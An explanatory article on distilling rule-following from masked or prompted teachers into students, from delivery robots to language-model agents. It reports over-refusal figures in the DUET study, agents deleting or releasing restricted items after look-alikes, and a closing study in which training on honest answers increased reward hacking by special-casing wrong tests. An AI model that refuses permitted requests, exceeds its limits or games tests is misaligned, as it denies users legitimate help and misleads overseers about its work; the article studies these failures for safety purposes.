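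These experiments measured scores in games without forbidden actions. Cao and Borrelli's race-track experiment counted violations, and its results suggest that the choice of which student collects the data also matters. A student that crashes constantly may record many unrecoverable situations and few of the recoverable ones that a competent student will encounter.

### Preventing harm during data collection

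In a simulator, the student can drive down the stairs as often as necessary. On a real robot, something has to stop it.

If the mask is available during training, the simplest solution is to apply it to the actions the robot carries out, while still training on the student's unmasked probabilities. When the student gives a high probability to driving at the stairs, the mask blocks the action, and training on the teacher's label lowers that probability. The training data never includes what happens after a violation, but this hardly matters if the violation itself is the harm we want to avoid.

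An early alternative was SafeDAgger, from *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016). It adds a safety policy that switches control from the student to a reference policy when the student is heading for danger. The safety policy decides when to switch without querying the reference policy, which matters when each query takes up an expert's time. In simulated driving, SafeDAgger needed fewer queries than DAgger and trained the student more efficiently. The student could also learn without a catastrophic experience, as long as the safety policy switched in time.

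Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, studied how a safe policy and a student should share control. Their safe policy, the *Safe Guide*, first trains in a simulator or laboratory, where violations do no damage. It receives a cost for unsafe behaviour and a bonus for moving around, but knows nothing about the later task. The student then learns that task in the target environment with the reward

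$$r' = r + \beta \ln \pi_{\text{guide}}(a \mid s)$$

plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The second term is a penalty for actions that the guide would be unlikely to take. The weight $\beta$ is high while the student is unsafe and falls as it becomes safer. (A masked guide would need a floor here, as with reverse KL.)

The researchers tried two ways of sharing control between the guide and the student. With "linear decay", the guide chooses fewer and fewer of the actions as training continues. With "control switch", the student starts every episode, and as soon as it incurs a cost, the guide takes over for the rest of the episode. The tests used simulated robots that had to reach a goal among hazards, with three layouts and ten training runs for each experiment.

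| Who chose the actions during training | Cost during training | Student acting alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Guide only | Within the limit | Did not learn a safe, high-scoring policy |
| Student only | Over the limit early on | Safe |
| Student, then guide after the first cost | Within the limit throughout | Safe and high-scoring |

Linear decay failed to stay within the limit in the two harder layouts. Yang, Simão and colleagues suggest that it collected too little data from the student early on.

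They also tested an older method in which an expert, already trained on the task, overrides the student whenever their actions differ too much. This kept training safe, but the student was unsafe when it acted alone. The researchers attribute this to the method's lack of a distillation term.

However, these results do not show how often a student would take a strictly forbidden action, because the researchers plotted the average cost per episode against a limit that tolerates a few unsafe actions and did not count individual violations. An earlier version of the work, *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reports that the method almost completely prevents violations of the safety constraints in the target task. More importantly, the control switch acts only after the first cost, when the delivery robot would already be on the stairs. A rule that allows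 no violations therefore needs a mask or shield that intervenes before the action.

### When no permitted action remains

While collecting data in a simulator, the student may enter a dead end that the teacher would have avoided, such as the polished ramp in the earlier grid example. Every action there leads to the stairs, so there is no correct label. Common mask code gives all actions equal probability in a dead end, which would teach the student to act at random. The rule part of the loss, $-\ln(1-m)$, if used, is infinite there because all of the student's probability is on forbidden actions.

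The way masks and losses work suggests the following approach, although it is not an experimental finding:

- End the simulated episode at the dead end, and leave that step out of the examples of rule-following.
- Go back to the last situation with a permitted action and give it extra weight in training. In the grid, this is the start, where a shield that looks two steps ahead forbids moving east. Learning this keeps the student off the ramp.
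- If some actions would do less damage than others, such as braking before an unavoidable collision, record the least harmful one as an emergency action, separately from the examples of permitted behaviour.

### Situations that look the same to the student

Student-collected data cannot help if the student lacks the information it needs. Suppose two corridors look identical to the robot's camera in dim light. In corridor A, the floor ahead is flat. In corridor B, there are stairs half a metre ahead. The teacher reads the exact distance to the stairs from the simulator, so it always drives forward in A and always turns left in B. The student visits both equally often and has to use the same probabilities in both:

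| Action | Teacher in A | Teacher in B | Best copy in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive forward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Turn left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The student minimizes forward KL by matching the average of the teacher's probabilities, so it breaks the rule in half of its visits to B. More examples cannot bring its loss below $\ln 2 = 0.693$. Always taking the most probable action may make things worse. If A accounts for 60% of the visits, the student will then drive forward every time it is in B.

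Researchers call this problem the *imitation gap*. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) state in *RAIL* that the gap disappears if, for any given student observation, the teacher's extra information does not change the teacher's action probabilities. For example, the teacher may know the exact distance to the stairs, as long as it uses that distance only where the student can also see the stairs.

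A teacher with extra information may also fail to show the student how to get that information. The TunnelVision test uses a grid with randomly placed obstacles, and an episode ends in failure if the agent hits one. The student sees only the three cells in front of it, so it has to turn and look before moving sideways. The teacher never does this because it sees all the neighbouring cells.

They compared several methods on this task and two others. In Corners, the teacher knows which corner of a grid contains the goal, but the student has to search for it. CollectHealth is a three-dimensional navigation task. The table gives the students' success rates, averaged over five training runs. The teachers succeeded in 93% to 100% of episodes.

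| Student's training | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation on the teacher's data | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Reward plus imitation (COSIL) | 28% | 0% | 8% |
| Teacher penalized for hard-to-copy actions (SITT) | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| Reward only, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |

DAgger helped a lot in CollectHealth but hardly at all in TunnelVision, where the teacher's recommended actions are wrong for an agent with a narrow view. Combining imitation with a reward did not help either, because the student still tended toward the teacher's behaviour. In the two grid tasks, students did better without a teacher.

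Mammadov and colleagues then repeated the experiments, giving the students the same information as their teachers. With every method, the students matched or came close to their teachers, which confirms that missing information caused the failures. Engineers can use the same test to diagnose a student that breaks a rule. If the violations stop when the student gets the teacher's observations, it lacked information. If they continue, the cause is more likely unfamiliar situations, too small a network or too little training.

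### Giving the student more information

A *memory* helps if the missing fact was visible earlier. Spigler suggests giving the student a memory network when only the teacher sees the full situation. Suppose a sign warns of the stairs in corridor B, but the robot's camera misses it in one visit out of ten. A student with a memory can turn left whenever it has seen the sign.

When the student has not seen a sign, it is in corridor A 10 times out of 11, so the best copy of the teacher drives forward with a probability of 0.91. It therefore breaks the rule in about 9% of its visits to B. This is a large improvement on 50%, but the student is now confident when it is wrong.

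Another *sensor* can provide a fact that was never visible. A downward-facing distance sensor would distinguish the two corridors. If it missed the stairs in 1% of visits to B, the best copy would break the rule in about 1% of those visits. Adding a sensor is probably the best solution if the rule depends on a single measurable quantity. But a robot with a reliable sensor may be able to compute the mask, so the engineers should ask whether they still need a student that acts without the mask.

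### Training a teacher that can be copied

If the student's information is fixed, engineers can change the teacher instead. The simplest way is to hide whatever the student cannot work out from the teacher's view, but engineers must know in advance what to hide. SITT, the method in the table that penalizes hard-to-copy actions, doesn't require this knowledge. However, it changes the teacher's objective and needs a carefully chosen penalty, and its teachers performed slightly worse in all three tasks.

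RAIL, short for Representation-Aligned Imitation Learning, makes the teacher act on a summary that the student can also compute. It uses two *encoders*, networks that turn observations into lists of numbers. One takes the teacher's observations and the other takes the student's. Each round of training has three stages:

1. The teacher acts in the environment, and the program records what both the teacher and the student would observe in each situation.
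2. The encoders learn to produce nearly the same numbers for two observations of the same situation, and different numbers for different situations. A further term in the loss keeps these changes from disrupting the policy.
3. The policy learns from reward, using the numbers from the teacher's encoder. The encoders stay fixed during this stage.

In deployment, the student's encoder replaces the teacher's, and the policy stays the same. RAIL therefore needs no separate imitation stage, so it is related to distillation but is not distillation in the usual sense.

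Keeping the encoders fixed in the third stage is essential. When Mammadov and colleagues let the reward change them too, the encoders passed on information that only the teacher had, and the student's success rate in TunnelVision fell from 100% to 18%. With the encoders fixed, a separate network recovered the goal corner in Corners from the teacher's numbers only 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing among four corners, but it recovered the agent's own position every time.

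Hitting an obstacle ends a TunnelVision episode in failure, so a success rate of 100% also means that the student had practically no collisions. This is encouraging for safety, but RAIL needs paired observations from the same situations, has no formal guarantee, and was tested only in simulation.

None of these teachers had a mask, and adding one creates a further difficulty. If the engineers add a mask that uses the exact distance to the stairs, the network's preferences may still be easy to copy, but the masked behaviour is not. The mask would block driving forward in corridor B and allow it in corridor A, so the teacher's behaviour would depend on the fact that RAIL kept from the policy. The engineers would have to compute the mask from the student's information as well.

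### Letting the student learn from reward

Students can also learn from the results of their own actions where the teacher's advice does not fit. Spigler describes several methods that automatically balance the teacher's guidance against the reward. The poor results for COSIL show that getting this balance wrong can be worse than having no teacher.

Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Stem*, combined the two for robot arms that handle objects near obstacles. A large model plans a short movement from camera images and an instruction, and a small policy adjusts the movement to avoid collisions. The small policy is the student, and its teacher is given the target object's location, which the student does not receive. The researchers wanted the student to learn to return to its task after a detour, which is hard to learn from reward alone. They trained it with the task's reward, a penalty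 for collisions, and a reverse KL term from the teacher weighted at 0.1.

Across six simulated settings with obstacles, the system completed its task without a collision in 52.8% of runs. The best alternative, a safety filter that corrected the large model's actions, did so in 23.7%. The system's collision rate still averaged 21%, compared with 26% and 29% for two versions of the filter, and in one of the three tasks the filters had slightly fewer collisions. The teacher was penalized for collisions but had no mask. These results are for the whole system, so they do not show how much distillation contributed.

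As with any reward added to imitation, this approach is safe only if violations cost the student more than they gain.

### Caution when situations cannot be told apart

If some ambiguity remains, the engineers can train the student to avoid any action that might be forbidden, instead of training it to average the teacher's behaviour. One way is to train a classifier that estimates, from the student's observations, the chance that the rule forbids each action. The engineers then remove from the teacher's labels every action whose chance is above a threshold, such as 1%. In the example with no sign and no extra sensor, the chance that driving forward is forbidden is 50%, so the student would learn to turn left in both corridors.

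The classifier resembles the learned mask described earlier, but the engineers use it only to prepare the labels, so the student still acts without a mask. The classifier must be well calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the actions it rates as 10% likely to be forbidden should actually be forbidden.

A higher weight on the rule part of the loss has a similar but weaker effect. With ten times the normal weight, the best student drives forward in one visit out of 11 instead of one out of two. Reverse KL can make the student much more cautious if the teacher sometimes takes the safe action in both situations. For example, if the teacher turns left with probability 0.1 in corridor A and the engineers set the minimum probability for forbidden actions at 0.00000001, the best student drives forward with probability of only 0.0003 under reverse KL, compared with 0.45 under forward KL.

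Caution reduces performance when the situation is harmless. A robot that always turns left can never deliver a parcel at the end of corridor A, and if every action might be forbidden, it has no safe option. The student needs a permitted way to get more information, such as turning its camera or waiting for a person to switch on the light. A teacher that already has this information will not demonstrate how to get it, so the engineers have to train the teacher with the student's limited view or reward the student for seeking information.

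## Language-model agents taught by a rule-following teacher

A language-model agent acts by writing text. To refund a customer, it writes a tool call, such as `refund(order=1182, amount=2400)`, and ordinary software carries it out. The model builds each call from many tokens, chosen one at a time, so there is no short list of possible actions to mask.

Programs can still enforce some rules exactly. If the agent may not refund more than $200, a program can read the amount in each call and reject any call over that limit. But no program can list every text that breaks the rule "do not explain how our fraud checks work", because an agent could reveal this in countless wordings. Engineers therefore usually either write the rule into the teacher's *prompt*, the text the model reads before answering, or let the teacher answer freely and keep only the answers that pass a check.

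Either method can pass violations on to the student. A prompt doesn't guarantee that the teacher follows the rule, and a student that copies the teacher perfectly also copies its violations. Selection removes only the violations that the check catches. Suppose the teacher breaks the rule in 20% of its answers, and the check catches 90% of these violations and never rejects a good answer. The check then accepts the 80% of answers that follow the rule and another 2% that break it, so about 2.4% (2/82) of the student's training examples are violations.

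### From context distillation to deliberative alignment

The idea of training a prompt into a model goes back to 2021, when Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described *context distillation* in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They had a long prompt of sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and wanted a model that behaved as if it had read the prompt. The teacher and the student start as the same model. The teacher reads the prompt $C$ before a text $x$, the student reads only $x$, and training minimizes

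$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x \mid C) \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}(x)\big)$$

This is the forward KL used for a masked teacher, except that a prompt replaces the mask. After training, the model no longer needs the prompt.

*Deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI published in December 2024, added written reasoning and a step that selects the training examples. A model receives a safety specification with a request and writes out how the specification applies before it answers. A second model, which also has the specification, scores the results. The engineers keep the high-scoring examples, delete the specification from the prompts, and train the student to produce both the reasoning and the answer. The student learns to recall the relevant rules without being shown them. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that comply with the specification.

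In several methods from 2026, the teacher is the student model itself, given a safety prompt or a written constitution. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Native Safety Travel?* that how safely the model behaves with the prompt limits how safe the student can become.

Context distillation and deliberative alignment put a fixed rule into the weights. An agent trained this way to respect the $200 limit needs no reminder, but if the company raises the limit to $300, the engineers have to train it again. Engineers can instead train a student to read its rules at run time and avoid whatever its prompt prohibits. One such agent could serve two companies with different limits. Neither kind of student has a mask. Tests of a student with a fixed rule need to check that it applies the rule in new situations, while tests of a student that reads its rules also need to check that it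 obeys rules it has never seen.

### DUET: learning to obey a rule in the prompt

*DUET* (Li, Li and Que, 2026) trains student models whose prompts still contain the rule. It studies business assistants whose prohibitions vary from request to request. For example, an assistant may be forbidden to reveal customers' personal data, its tool definitions or a fraud threshold.

Prompting alone worked poorly. With the prohibition in its prompt, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, complied on only 43.8% of the requests designed to make it break the rule. The researchers then added a cue, a short reminder at the start of the model's reasoning to comply and to decide carefully whether to answer. This raised compliance to 59.3%. With a newer model, Qwen3-8B, the cue raised compliance from 64.5% to 80.2% but also increased *over-refusal*, the rejection of requests that the rule permits. The share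 of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 86% to 46%.

DUET uses two copies of one teacher model with identical weights. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student reads the business context, the prohibition and a request, and writes a response.
2. Both teachers go through this response and compute the probabilities of the next token at every position. One teacher sees the prohibition and the cue, and the other sees neither.
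3. The program measures how much the teachers disagree at each position. It keeps the tenth of positions with the most disagreement, plus up to two tokens on either side of each.
4. On tempting requests, the student trains only at these positions.

With $p^+$ as the probabilities of the teacher that sees the rule and $p^-$ as those of the teacher that does not, the disagreement is the average of the KL divergence in both orders:

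$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^+ \,\|\, p^-) + \mathrm{KL}(p^- \,\|\, p^+)\big]$$

Most tokens in a response have nothing to do with the rule, so training on all of them weakens the training signal for the rule. The student's own mistakes can also distort the teacher's predictions. Once the student has written half of a customer's phone number, even the teacher with the rule may predict the next digit. Its prediction then matches that of the teacher without the rule, and the program skips that position.

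Only one of the teachers has the cue, so some of the disagreement may reflect a general reminder to be careful. Li and colleagues are therefore not quite right to argue that, since the weights are the same, any disagreement must come from the prohibition.

The loss has three terms for tempting requests. Suppose the student has reached a point where the next token could begin a refusal or begin the phone number:

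| Next token | Teacher without the rule | Teacher with the rule | Extrapolated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins a refusal | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Begins the phone number | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

- The *pull* is the forward KL from the teacher with the rule. On its own, it would train the student to start giving out the number 30% of the time.
- The *push* lowers the student's probability of each token that the teacher without the rule prefers. Its weight is the difference between the two teachers, here 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 for the phone number.
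- The *extrapolated target* goes beyond the teacher with the rule, in the direction away from the other teacher. If $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the teachers' scores before the softmax, the target's scores are $z^+ - \gamma\,(z^- - z^+)$. The last column uses $\gamma = 1$, and the student trains toward it with another forward KL.

Like a mask, the extrapolated target suppresses forbidden tokens, but nobody has to list them. It lowers the phone number's probability from 0.30 to 0.03, though not to zero. This reduction depends on the rule changing the teacher's probabilities. If both teachers gave the number a probability of 0.80, there would be no difference to extrapolate.

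For harmless requests, a fourth term also trains the student to copy the teacher with the rule, so that the student keeps answering them.

The training set had about 2,500 items, three-quarters of them tempting. The test set had 600 tempting requests and 100 harmless ones. Some tempting requests asked for the forbidden content directly or disguised the question as a business task, and others were reworded to look innocent. A language model judged the answers. The table gives compliance on tempting requests and usefulness on harmless ones for students with 1.5 billion (Qwen2.5) and 1.7 billion (Qwen3) parameters:

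| Model | Qwen2.5, compliance | Qwen2.5, usefulness | Qwen3, compliance | Qwen3, usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.8% | 95% | 64.5% | 86% |
| Teacher with cue | 59.3% | 89% | 80.2% | 46% |
| Untrained student | 41.5% | 79% | 46.8% | 86% |
| One teacher, forward KL | 51.0% | 87% | 81.3% | 84% |
| One teacher, reverse KL | 54.8% | 91% | 81.0% | 88% |
| AlignDistil | 43.5% | 86% | 55.5% | 71% |
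| TIP | 54.5% | 92% | 80.0% | 90% |
| DUET | 72.3% | 93% | 83.8% | 88% |

AlignDistil builds its targets from two models trained toward opposite preferences. TIP selects the tokens where the student is uncertain or differs from its teacher. In another run, Qwen3-8B learned from two copies of itself and reached 85.2% compliance and 91% usefulness.

The Qwen2.5 student complied far more often than its teacher, which would not be expected if it had only copied the teacher. DUET beat ordinary distillation by at least 17 points with the weaker Qwen2.5 teacher, but by only about 2.5 points with Qwen3, where a single teacher already worked well.

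Even the best student broke the rule on about one in seven tempting requests, whereas a working mask would have prevented every violation. These requests were chosen to be difficult, so the violation rate would probably be lower in ordinary use.

For a student that reads its rules, the most important test items are the 200 tempting requests with prohibitions that never appeared in training, but the main results combine them with 400 familiar ones. If the 8-billion-parameter student had complied on all 400 familiar requests, its average of 85.2% would mean only about 56% on the unseen ones. SysBench, an outside benchmark, provides some evidence of how far the training carries over. The smallest student satisfied 34.4% of the constraints in unfamiliar prompts, up from 30.4% before training, while its teacher with the cue satisfied 62.5%. This small gain is weak support for the researchers'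 claim that the method teaches a general ability to follow prohibitions.

They also removed one part of the method at a time, using the Qwen2.5 student:

| Version | Compliance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.3% | 93% |
| Responses written by the teacher | 58.3% | 90% |
| Only the teacher with the rule | 58.8% | 89% |
| Training on every token | 66.0% | 88% |
| No pull | 66.2% | 90% |
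| No push | 67.0% | 89% |
| No extrapolated target | 63.7% | 90% |
| No training on harmless requests | 73.0% | 62% |

In the last row, which omits the term for harmless requests, compliance is slightly higher, but the agent refuses nearly four in ten harmless requests. An engineer who measured only violations would choose this version without noticing the over-refusal.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in a monitor that can interrupt other agents. The monitor learns from a copy of itself. On safe steps, this teacher copy is given rules drawn from the monitor's past false alarms.

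### Paired Decision Distillation: training out a bad habit

Tian and colleagues study on-device agents that work without a written rule, unlike DUET's students, which read their prohibition. For example, the prompt tells the agent to delete old files but does not mention legal holds, so the agent has to infer from a file's record that it should leave the file alone.

These agents often take a forbidden action after correctly taking a similar one that was allowed. Suppose an agent works through ten files. The third was under a legal hold that the legal department has since lifted, so the agent correctly deletes it. The seventh is still under a hold, but the agent is now more likely to delete it because it deleted the third.

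Tian and colleagues measured this with pairs of queues that differed only in the third item, which was ordinary in one queue and a *look-alike* in the other. A look-alike had the same kind of marking as the restricted item, but someone in authority had lifted its restriction. The tasks were deleting files, approving refunds and removing software packages. A program detected violations by reading the tool calls.

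The look-alike lowered the safe rate, the share of episodes without a violation, in all 13 models tested, which came from nine developers. The size of the drop varied widely. The most affected model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, went from 84 violations in 1,536 episodes to 813. The least affected, Seed-OSS-36B, went from none to 4. The table gives six examples, including the results after the training described below:

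| Agent | Safe rate, ordinary item | Safe rate, look-alike | Look-alike, after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 94.5% | 47.1% | 100% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 74.5% | 52.1% | 100% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 77.6% | 67.2% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0% | 69.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 76.6% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | 96.2% | 99.99% |

Always choosing the most probable token did not remove the effect, and repeated requests made it worse. When the cloud model sent the same request ten times, each in a new session, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning released the restricted item at least once in 75% of cases with a look-alike in the queue, compared with 18% of cases without one.

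The agents seem to copy their own earlier decision. When the researchers edited the history so that the agent had skipped the look-alike, it became more likely to skip the restricted item too. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect. The researchers also examined the internal activity of two models, and it still distinguished the restricted item from an ordinary one. Most agents that had to give a verdict before acting called the restricted item "allowed" when they released it after a look-alike. So the agents had the information they needed but applied the rule wrongly.

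*Paired Decision Distillation* trains this habit out by showing the student a correct release and a correct refusal in the same conversation:

1. A program generates 384 queues, each containing a restricted item and a look-alike. The look-alike comes first in some queues and second in others. Each queue also has a mirror, in which the restriction on the restricted item has been lifted.
2. The teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, works through every queue and mirror once. The program discards a conversation if a reply is not a valid tool call or if the teacher did not see every item.
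3. The program counts the queues in which the teacher released the restricted item. If there are more than 19 in 384, training stops there.
4. The student trains on four of the teacher's decisions per conversation: one on the look-alike, one on the restricted item, one on an ordinary item, and one to move on to the next item.
5. The engineers accept the student only if it still completes ordinary items and does not ask the user about them noticeably more often than before.

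The loss is the cross-entropy on the teacher's replies. All students learned from the same 2,808 examples, and training changed only an adapter, a small, removable set of extra weights.

The limit of 19 allows the teacher a violation rate of nearly 5%. The program never compares the teacher's individual decisions with the items' true status, so the student would learn any violations below the limit. The teacher did better than the limit requires, committing no violations in 192 test episodes that contained a look-alike. Still, the items' status is available from the program that generated them, so engineers could easily discard every conversation with a violation, and they should do so if the rule is strict.

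The choice of teacher and the look-alikes in the training queues both turned out to be essential. The table gives safe rates after a look-alike for three students:

| Student | Before training | Full method | No look-alikes in training | Affected teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.3% | 100% | 93.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.3% | 100% | 97.7% | 36.5% |
| granite-4.2-8B | 81.8% | 100% | 42.1% | 38.5% |

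The affected teacher was Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, and its students became far less safe than before training. For this comparison, the researchers reduced the conversations to the actions alone. Students of the usual teacher had no violations in that format either, so the format did not cause the drop in safety. Without look-alikes in training, granite-4.2-8B also became much less safe, even though its training examples came from the good teacher. Training on every turn instead of four gave safe rates of 99.8% to 100% but took more than four times as long.

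Tian and colleagues checked for over-refusal, which the mirrors already discourage because the student has to release the same record in one conversation that it withholds in another. All eleven distilled agents released the look-alike at least as often as before training. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, none became more than 5 points worse, even allowing for statistical uncertainty, and one refused 11.6 points fewer requests. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, any loss was below 4 points. The results for following instructions were less clear. GLM-4.7-Flash lost about 4 points, and the loss could be as high as 7.6.

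The researchers also tested the agents on timesheets and maintenance orders, kinds of task that had not appeared in training. Distillation still removed at least 96% of the look-alike's effect in most agents, but it removed only about 9% in Nemotron-Cascade-2, which had a perfect record on new queues of the familiar kinds. The result for Jais-3-7B was too uncertain to interpret, because the look-alike hardly affected it on these tasks to begin with. The new tasks came from the same generator as the training queues, so agents may do worse on real tasks.

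### Whose responses to train on

Paired Decision Distillation successfully trains the student on the teacher's conversations. In DUET, the same choice cut compliance from 72.3% to 58.3%. The difference is probably due to the tasks. In a queue, the next item arrives regardless of what the agent just decided, and each decision is one short tool call, so the student's conversations stay close to the teacher's. In a long written response, the student's errors can compound from one token to the next.

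Shang and colleagues compared the two choices for general safety training. Their teacher, SafeLM, had learned to refuse harmful requests during its original training on web text, from which its developers had rewritten the dangerous parts. The student, SmolLM2, was a model of the same size with ordinary training. All the versions in the table also had the usual safety training that follows. The researchers then trained each of them further on school-level maths problems, which contain nothing harmful, because such training often weakens a model's safety. The first two columns of figures give the share of harmful requests that the model complied with:

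| Model | Before maths training | After maths training | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| Student, no distillation | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| Student, teacher's responses | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| Student, its own responses | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |

The two distilled students looked almost equally safe before the maths training. Afterwards, the student that had learned from the teacher's responses was no safer than one without distillation, while the one that had learned from its own responses complied a third as often. So engineers who plan to adapt a student after distillation can predict little about its final safety from a test done before the adaptation.

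The on-policy student trained with a reverse KL loss and the off-policy student with a forward KL loss, so the source of the responses may not explain the whole gap between them. The choice of teacher also matters. When the student learned on-policy from an ordinary model with standard safety training, its rate after the maths training was 15.82%.

On-policy distillation from SafeLM also made larger students from another model family safer. After the maths training, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters complied with 11.6% of harmful requests, compared with 18.7% without distillation. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters complied with 11.9%, compared with 16.7% without distillation. However, when harmful examples were deliberately included and made up 20% or more of the later training data, the small distilled student was no safer than the one without distillation.

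These tests use openly harmful requests, which most models have seen many examples of, so they are only indirect evidence about company rules on refunds or files. But on-policy distillation appears to be the better default for agents that write long responses, since DUET found the same advantage when it changed only the source of the responses.

### Learning the procedure or only the rules in training

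A student may follow the rules it trained on without learning to handle rules in general. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a teacher that never makes mistakes.

Their task was to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an agent's tool call. The main set, GlassGate, has nine rules about ten facts, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. One rule blocks a call if it contains login credentials, goes to a public or unknown site, and uses a tool that sends data out. A good explanation of that block names only those three facts. The named facts must be enough to determine the decision whatever the other facts are, and none may be unnecessary.

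The student doesn't see the rules. It can ask what the decision would be for an altered request, or whether a given list of facts is enough to force the decision. It has 30 turns. A simple algorithm always solves the task in ten:

1. Start with all ten facts on the list.
2. Take one fact off and ask whether the rest still force the decision.
3. If they do, leave it off. If not, put it back.
4. Repeat this for each of the other facts.

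The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, on records of this algorithm at work. They trained other copies on records of two large Claude models from Anthropic, keeping only those that ended in a correct answer. For comparison, they also tested a smaller Claude model, Haiku 4.5, which had no training on the task but did have an instruction to remove unnecessary facts. The table gives the share of exactly right explanations:

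| Explainer | GlassGate | Three unfamiliar sets of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 2,000 records of the algorithm | 92% | 48% |
| Student, 148 records of the algorithm | 69% | 40% |
| Student, 148 records of Claude models | 53% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 100% |

Before training, the student got none of the GlassGate explanations right. With the same number of records, it scored higher on GlassGate when taught by the algorithm than by the large model in all three pairs of training runs, by 16, 47 and 61 points. Every record from either teacher ended in a correct answer, so the difference must come from how the teachers reached their answers. A fixed routine may be easier for a small model to copy than a large model's more varied approach.

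With unfamiliar rules, the best student still named enough facts to force the decision 94% of the time, but it often included unnecessary ones. It had learned a routine of about ten checks and went through it even when there were only three facts to check. Most of these rule sets were simpler than GlassGate, and Haiku explained all 47 test decisions correctly.

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, in case GlassGate was an unusually poor set of rules to learn from. They trained a student on 80 records of the algorithm applied to five public sets of rules. The student explained 92% of decisions correctly under public rules but only 28% under GlassGate.

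Further training by trial and error did not fix the problem, even though the program could score every answer exactly. The extra training raised the GlassGate score of a student taught by Claude models from 53% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second attempt from a similar starting point, the score fell to 6%.

Explaining a rule's decisions is a different task from obeying the rule, and most of these results come from a single training run. Still, they suggest that a student that has to read its rules at run time needs more than a perfect teacher. It should be trained on many different rules and tested on new ones. It is unclear how many rules it needs, since the student with the most varied training was trained on only five sets of rules and 80 records.

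## What the student may learn besides the rule

A mask stops a teacher from taking forbidden actions, but the teacher's network may still favour them, as the robot's did in the first staircase example. The mask only *suppressed* the robot's behaviour, which would return if the mask failed. A robot with a different *disposition* would avoid the stairs even without a mask. A student acts without a mask, so its safety depends on its disposition.

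A student trained only on the teacher's permitted choices may still pick up the teacher's tendency to break the rule. Experiments on language models show that a similar effect can occur, though some students are more at risk than others.

### How clean examples can carry a tendency

Some permitted actions lead to situations where the student could take a forbidden one. Suppose the robot learned its job without the staircase rule and found that the stairs save a minute, and the engineers added the mask later. The robot still drives to the landing on half of its deliveries, where the mask makes it turn away. Every action in its records is permitted, but a student that copies them will also visit the landing on half of its deliveries. If the student tries to take the stairs with a probability of 0.001 per visit, it has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 deliveries, compared with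 1% for a student that visits the landing on one delivery in 100.

A tendency may also pass from teacher to student through the network's weights, without leaving a trace in the recorded actions. This idea comes from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025). According to the theory, as summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), training a student on a teacher's outputs moves it toward the teacher under suitable conditions, if both started with the same weights.

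A simplified calculation shows why. Let the student start with weights $\theta$ and the teacher have weights $\theta + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change that includes the bad tendency. Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for an action in situation $x$. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate of $\eta$, one training step changes the student's weights by about

$$\eta\,\big(\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta\big)\,\nabla f(x)$$

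The component of this change along $\Delta$ is proportional to $(\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta)^2$, which is never negative. A harmless record from the corridor can therefore move the student toward weights that make it more likely to take the stairs. If the student starts from unrelated weights, its gradients differ from the teacher's and the argument no longer holds.

The calculation also assumes that the student copies the network's own output, not a target of zero set by the mask. The risk therefore comes mainly from records in which the mask did not change the network's output.

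### Honest answers that increased cheating

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found that training a language model only on honest answers made it cheat more. Their model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, wrote short programs for problems whose test cases included a wrong one. One such test listed 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass a wrong test only by treating its inputs as a special case, which the researchers counted as cheating.

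The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases. It cheated in 28% of its answers.
2. They sampled ten answers per problem and kept only honest ones. A second model judged the answers, and the researchers removed two or three cheating answers that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the instruction about passing the tests and trained GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers.

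This is context distillation with a bad prompt. The selection in step 2 works like a mask on whole answers, because it blocks the cheating but leaves the instruction's other effects in place.

After training on honest answers without the instruction used to produce them, the student cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept that instruction in the prompt during training, cheating fell.

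The examples also contained the model's reasoning, which probably passed on the tendency. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In some, the model considered a workaround but then wrote the correct program. A student that copies this reasoning learns to think about the tests, and it may not always reject the workaround.

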